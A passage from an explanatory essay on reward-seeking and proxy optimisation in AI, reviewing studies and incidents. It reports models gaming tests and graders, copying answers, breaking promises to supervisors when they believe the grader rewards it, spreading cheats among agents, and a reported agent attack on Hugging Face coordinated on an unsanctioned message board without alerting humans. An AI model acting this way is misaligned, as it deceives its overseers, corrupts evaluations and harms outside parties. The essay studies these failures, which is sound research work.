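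If 1% of attempts include reward-seeking at the start, about 26 environments are enough. At 0.1% it takes about 260, and at 0.01% about 2,600. The full toy model behaves similarly, and plotting the required number of environments against the starting probability on log-log axes gives a nearly straight line. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same general pattern, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

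The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. A commenter objects that reasoning about the score also takes effort. If that reasoning only works by drawing on local skill, training might develop the skill and drop the extra reasoning. More varied environments should also favour skills that transfer well but aren't forms of reward-seeking, such as arithmetic.

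*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives some support to the idea that successes in different settings can strengthen one shared habit. It tested whether a small model would learn to switch to another action after its own failures. With too few successes in training, the model kept its old habits. When the number of successes passed a threshold, it learned to switch across different rules, apparently because each success strengthened the same mechanism. The experiments covered only one kind of conflict and did not include reinforcement learning on a real pretrained language model.

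Even if training favors a general strategy, that strategy may not be pursuit of the proxy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Good motivations can also earn close to the highest reward if the training is set up to allow it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies the model happens to try early, since whatever succeeds first gets more practice.

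The evidence from language models is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which cheating spread across graded tasks but hardly beyond them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce a reported rise in reward-seeking on an open model.

Training in varied environments makes exploits that work in only one of them less worthwhile. Any strategy that works in most of them remains, whether it is honest competence, reward-seeking or a fixed goal that happened to score well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of an AI that was supposed to promote dumbbells but learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. The AI could pursue that goal in every environment without thinking about reward.

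### Searching at run time and learning a policy

The goal of the AI with the dumbbells is built into a trained policy, whereas the planners in the earlier experiments searched for a high score each time they acted. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes these two kinds of system. A *direct* optimiser solves each problem from scratch, as CEM and tree search do. An *amortised* optimiser does the heavy computation during training, when it learns a function that maps situations directly to good responses. A chess player optimises directly when calculating variations, but relies on amortised work when seeing the right move at a glance.

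A direct optimiser gets better with more computing at run time, while an amortised one is limited by its training data and how well it generalises. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, a network picks out promising moves, tree search improves on those choices, and the network then trains on the results.

Direct search and trained policies find different exploits. A direct search can find an evaluator's error on the current problem even if nobody has seen that error before. A policy mostly repeats what worked in training. If an error occurs once in a million attempts and training lasts for 100,000 attempts, the policy has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and a single success may not be enough for the policy to learn to repeat it. After training, the policy may not use the evaluator at all, in which case it can't exploit the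 evaluator's errors on new problems.

The ten-step plan is even rarer at first. But if the evaluator gives partial credit, training can reinforce the steps one at a time until the complete plan makes up about a third of the outputs. A search over three or four candidates will then usually include it. An error that earned no reward along the way stays as rare as before. A trained policy with a little search may therefore pursue the proxy much more competently than a strong search over random plans.

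Millidge argues that deep learning mostly produces amortised optimisers, while many of the classic arguments about AI risk are about direct ones. This is a good reason not to expect a trained policy to find the most extreme point of its evaluator. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a policy will pursue the proxy coherently, because a policy can learn to plan. A language model that writes out several options and compares them is searching at run time, and it compares them by a learned criterion. If that criterion is a flawed goal, correcting the evaluator won't change the policy until someone retrains it.

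### Which conditions are needed

No condition in the table seems sufficient by itself. If Cohen and colleagues' argument is right, the assumptions in the last row would be sufficient together.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system can carry out many steps that depend on one another | Seems necessary | Without this ability, it can't reach an outcome that takes sustained work |
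| The same kind of outcome keeps scoring well as the system changes the world | Seems necessary | Otherwise its actions at different times would work towards different things |
| Scores come from executed outcomes | Helpful | A planner with accurate predictions can do without it |
| The world model is accurate over long horizons | Helpful, and necessary for long plans that the system can't practise or revise | A policy can learn many routines by trial and error |
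| Designers retrain the evaluator on its exploits | Helpful | A simple counter may have few errors to begin with |
| The system can affect how it is scored | Helpful | Paralysing people's faces raises a smile score without any tampering |
| Training is varied enough to favour a general strategy | Helpful | Designers can give a planner the proxy as its goal directly |
| The agent plans for long-run reward, and all six assumptions of Cohen and colleagues hold | Sufficient if their argument is right | Controlling the reward would then be its best plan in almost any situation |

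## What language-model agents do under pressure to score well

A language-model agent can read files, run code and search the web, so it can often access the tests that determine its score or the answers they check for. A single incident of cheating rarely shows whether the model has learned only one shortcut or would act to raise its score in almost any situation.

### Cheating in evaluations

In late 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, described how AI models cheat on evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. In *solution contamination*, a model finds the answer instead of working it out, for example by downloading a newer version of a program with the bug already fixed. In *grader gaming*, a model exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by adding code that works only for the test cases.

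NIST found few clear cases of cheating in its own logs. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 0.1% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used an answer from the internet to solve a Cybench exercise, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models rewrite tests and scoring code, often successfully. The company Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass, and found that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks. More capable models generally cheated more.

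The impossible tasks probably explain much of the difference in rates. If no honest solution can pass, a search for anything that passes can only find a cheat. Similarly, a search over random plans finds an error in the evaluator long before it finds a working ten-step plan.

Most of these cheats are narrow tricks. A model can copy an answer from a website without knowing how the grader works, and code written for one set of test cases is useless for the next. But the same models can exploit several kinds of loophole. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on hacking exercises and that all of them cheated to some extent. They searched for solutions online, attacked unrelated systems and probed the evaluation software. This suggests a more general tendency, but we can't tell from a list of incidents what the behaviour is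 aimed at.

### Misbehaviour outside the graded task

Wang and colleagues argue that small shortcuts can grow into a general strategy because a model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make the model misbehave more widely, including on prompts unlike those in training.

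*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy. The training instructions permit the cheat, so the reward no longer conflicts with what the model has been told to do. Cheating also does not always spread, since in the experiment that Astral Codex Ten described, it hardly went beyond graded tasks.

Misbehaviour that spreads beyond graded tasks is not necessarily an attempt to score well. Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tests and then lies in a conversation that nobody grades. The lie doesn't improve its score, so the model may have just become more willing to break rules. A reward-seeking model would lie only if it expected lying to score well, so changing that expectation should change its behaviour.

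### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, turned this idea into a test:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat an invented fact as true. They might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones.
2. Train one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
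3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use them more often than the second. The documents have to describe both the grader's preference and the users', because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume that users shared it. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

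Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt worked less well. Models sometimes recognised this as a test and sided with the users because they expected evaluators to reward that.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four sources of preferences: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. For this, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

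Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader, though this trend was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' behavior changed comparatively little when the other three sources conflicted with each other, so the later ones weren't just following all the documents more closely.

The team also tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a particular editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

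| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about 2 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded task completion as when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

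The pattern extends from quotation marks to broken promises, so a trick that worked on one kind of test couldn't explain it. This is reward-seeking, which can look like good behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the late checkpoint that believed honesty was rewarded would have found it honest 91% of the time.

Another result links a narrow cheat to this broader tendency. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two open models on programming tasks, and both learned to pass by rewriting the tests. On short Python tasks, the difference in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to do that. The small effect on Kimi K2.5 suggests that models differ widely in how much they generalise.

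To check the method, the team also trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

The rise during training comes from a single run. The o3 figures describe checkpoints without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. Nearly all the tasks were short, so the results show that a model's choices can follow the score in different situations, but not that it would work towards a high score for days.

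Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler test, but it misses some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's tendency to cheat can also change without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

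When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat that had passed the tests, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

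An accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating can be accepted and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only the record's information about the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. An agent seeking only acceptance would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so some of the spread probably comes from agents using whatever working code they see.

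Vaid concludes that cheating generalises to new tasks, but the evidence for this is limited:

| What the agent had before its new problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Only notes from the agent that solved the earlier problem | 39% | 32% |

The cheating mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. The new problem was also a programming problem with a faulty test, so even the first row shows cheating that carried over to a very similar task.

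Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which one planted agent always cheated and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Whether cheating spread depended heavily on the problem. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they warned the others that the test was faulty. In networks working on a second problem, the agents followed the rule in all 3,055 recorded cases.

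Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. More capable models therefore don't necessarily cheat more, though Vaid notes another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

In these experiments, agents mostly repeated a local trick because their instructions or teammates made it seem acceptable. They had little opportunity to do anything more ambitious, because each worked on a single small problem with at most 20 tool calls.

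### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

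Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents looked for a way to get past this imagined check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several.

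| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR did not check these labels in detail. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model's analysis was often unreliable.

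Even so, the agents were clearly doing more than using a local trick. They divided up the work, kept at it for days and passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Many of their actions were useful only as parts of a longer plan. About two thirds of the agents also sought infrastructure or credentials that could serve many purposes, as one would expect if a score is hard to reach without more resources.

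The attack is also relevant to whether an agent that fools its evaluator is dangerous. Unlike an agent that rates its own plans, these agents had an external scorer that would run only after they finished, so learning about it gave them a reason to act on the world. Their actions harmed a company that had nothing to do with their score.

But pursuit of the score doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of them had little to lose, since they believed they had already spoiled their chances or had almost run out of time. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated before deciding that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

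Redwood Research offers another explanation. Training models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for other agents, may have taught them to comply with and copy other agents, even when those agents misbehave. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both explanations may be partly right, because an agent can adopt its peers' plan without considering whether the plan would raise its own score.

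The share of agents that joined is also a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

This may also help explain why none of them tried to alert anyone. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human. Some agents did object in a DeepMind experiment described by the technology site tbreak. A way of faking proofs spread through the group, which used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

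The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent but often not very competent. Some crashed their own runs, raised false alarms or confidently predicted events that never happened, and the agents spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. An attack can therefore have a fairly steady aim even when its individual steps are erratic.

### Errors that differ from run to run

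Other researchers expect erratic behaviour to be the main problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

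Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which the model gives with probability *p*, and the model otherwise answers correctly. If the error is measured as a squared distance, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, bias² is 2*p*² and variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance, is then 1 − *p*. A model that gives the wrong answer in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 10%, while one that gives it in 10% of runs has an error-incoherence of 90%, so a model can score higher on this measure while making fewer errors.

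Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety.

Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Telling models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, making errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

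As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved more quickly at aiming for the right point than at taking a long series of steps without drifting off course.

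Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This sounds like a prediction of adversarial outputs instead of coherent pursuit of the proxy. But variance between runs and local exploitation are different things, and either can occur without the other:

| | Same result in every run | Different results between runs |
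|---|---|---|
| Local trick | A model answers every mathematics problem with the same empty sentence, because the evaluator finds no mistake in it | A search finds a different evaluator error each time |
| Pursuit of the score across situations | A model breaks its promise whenever it believes the grader rewards that | An agent always tries to raise its score, but uses whichever loophole it notices first |

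An agent could cheat in every run by choosing at random among ten loopholes that each produce a different wrong answer. With squared error, its bias² would be 1.1 and its variance 0.9. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that counts as inconsistent, would therefore be 45%, even though the agent pursued the score every time.

The broken promises in Højmark and colleagues' experiment show the same problem with real data. If only broken promises count as errors, the late checkpoint's error-incoherence is 13% when it believes the grader rewards completing the task, and 91% when it believes the grader rewards honesty. The same checkpoint, on the same task, leans towards what it believes the grader rewards in both cases. The measure changes because the grader's supposed preference matches the right behaviour only when that preference is for honesty.

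Selection can also make inconsistent errors consistent. Suppose a model uses one exploit in 1% of its attempts and otherwise answers correctly, so its error-incoherence is 99%. If a system generates 300 attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the exploit always scores highest, the system returns the exploit about 95% of the time. The system's error-incoherence is therefore about 5%. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by repeatedly rewarding the exploit.

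Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had correct answers or reliable tests. If the training objective were flawed, they would expect that flaw to account for most of the error as models became more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a system optimises a flawed proxy, and they conclude that research on reward hacking has become more important.

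The models they tested also all date from 2025, several generations before Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models in Vaid's experiments. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for days, far longer than it takes to answer a multiple-choice question. Mistakes have more time to build up over such long runs, so individual agents may well become less consistent.

But groups of agents can correct some of these mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers made the remaining errors more consistent, and they expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. Agents could do something similar on the message board. When one agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of system resets would come, others soon refuted it, and when an agent was running out of time, another could continue from its notes.
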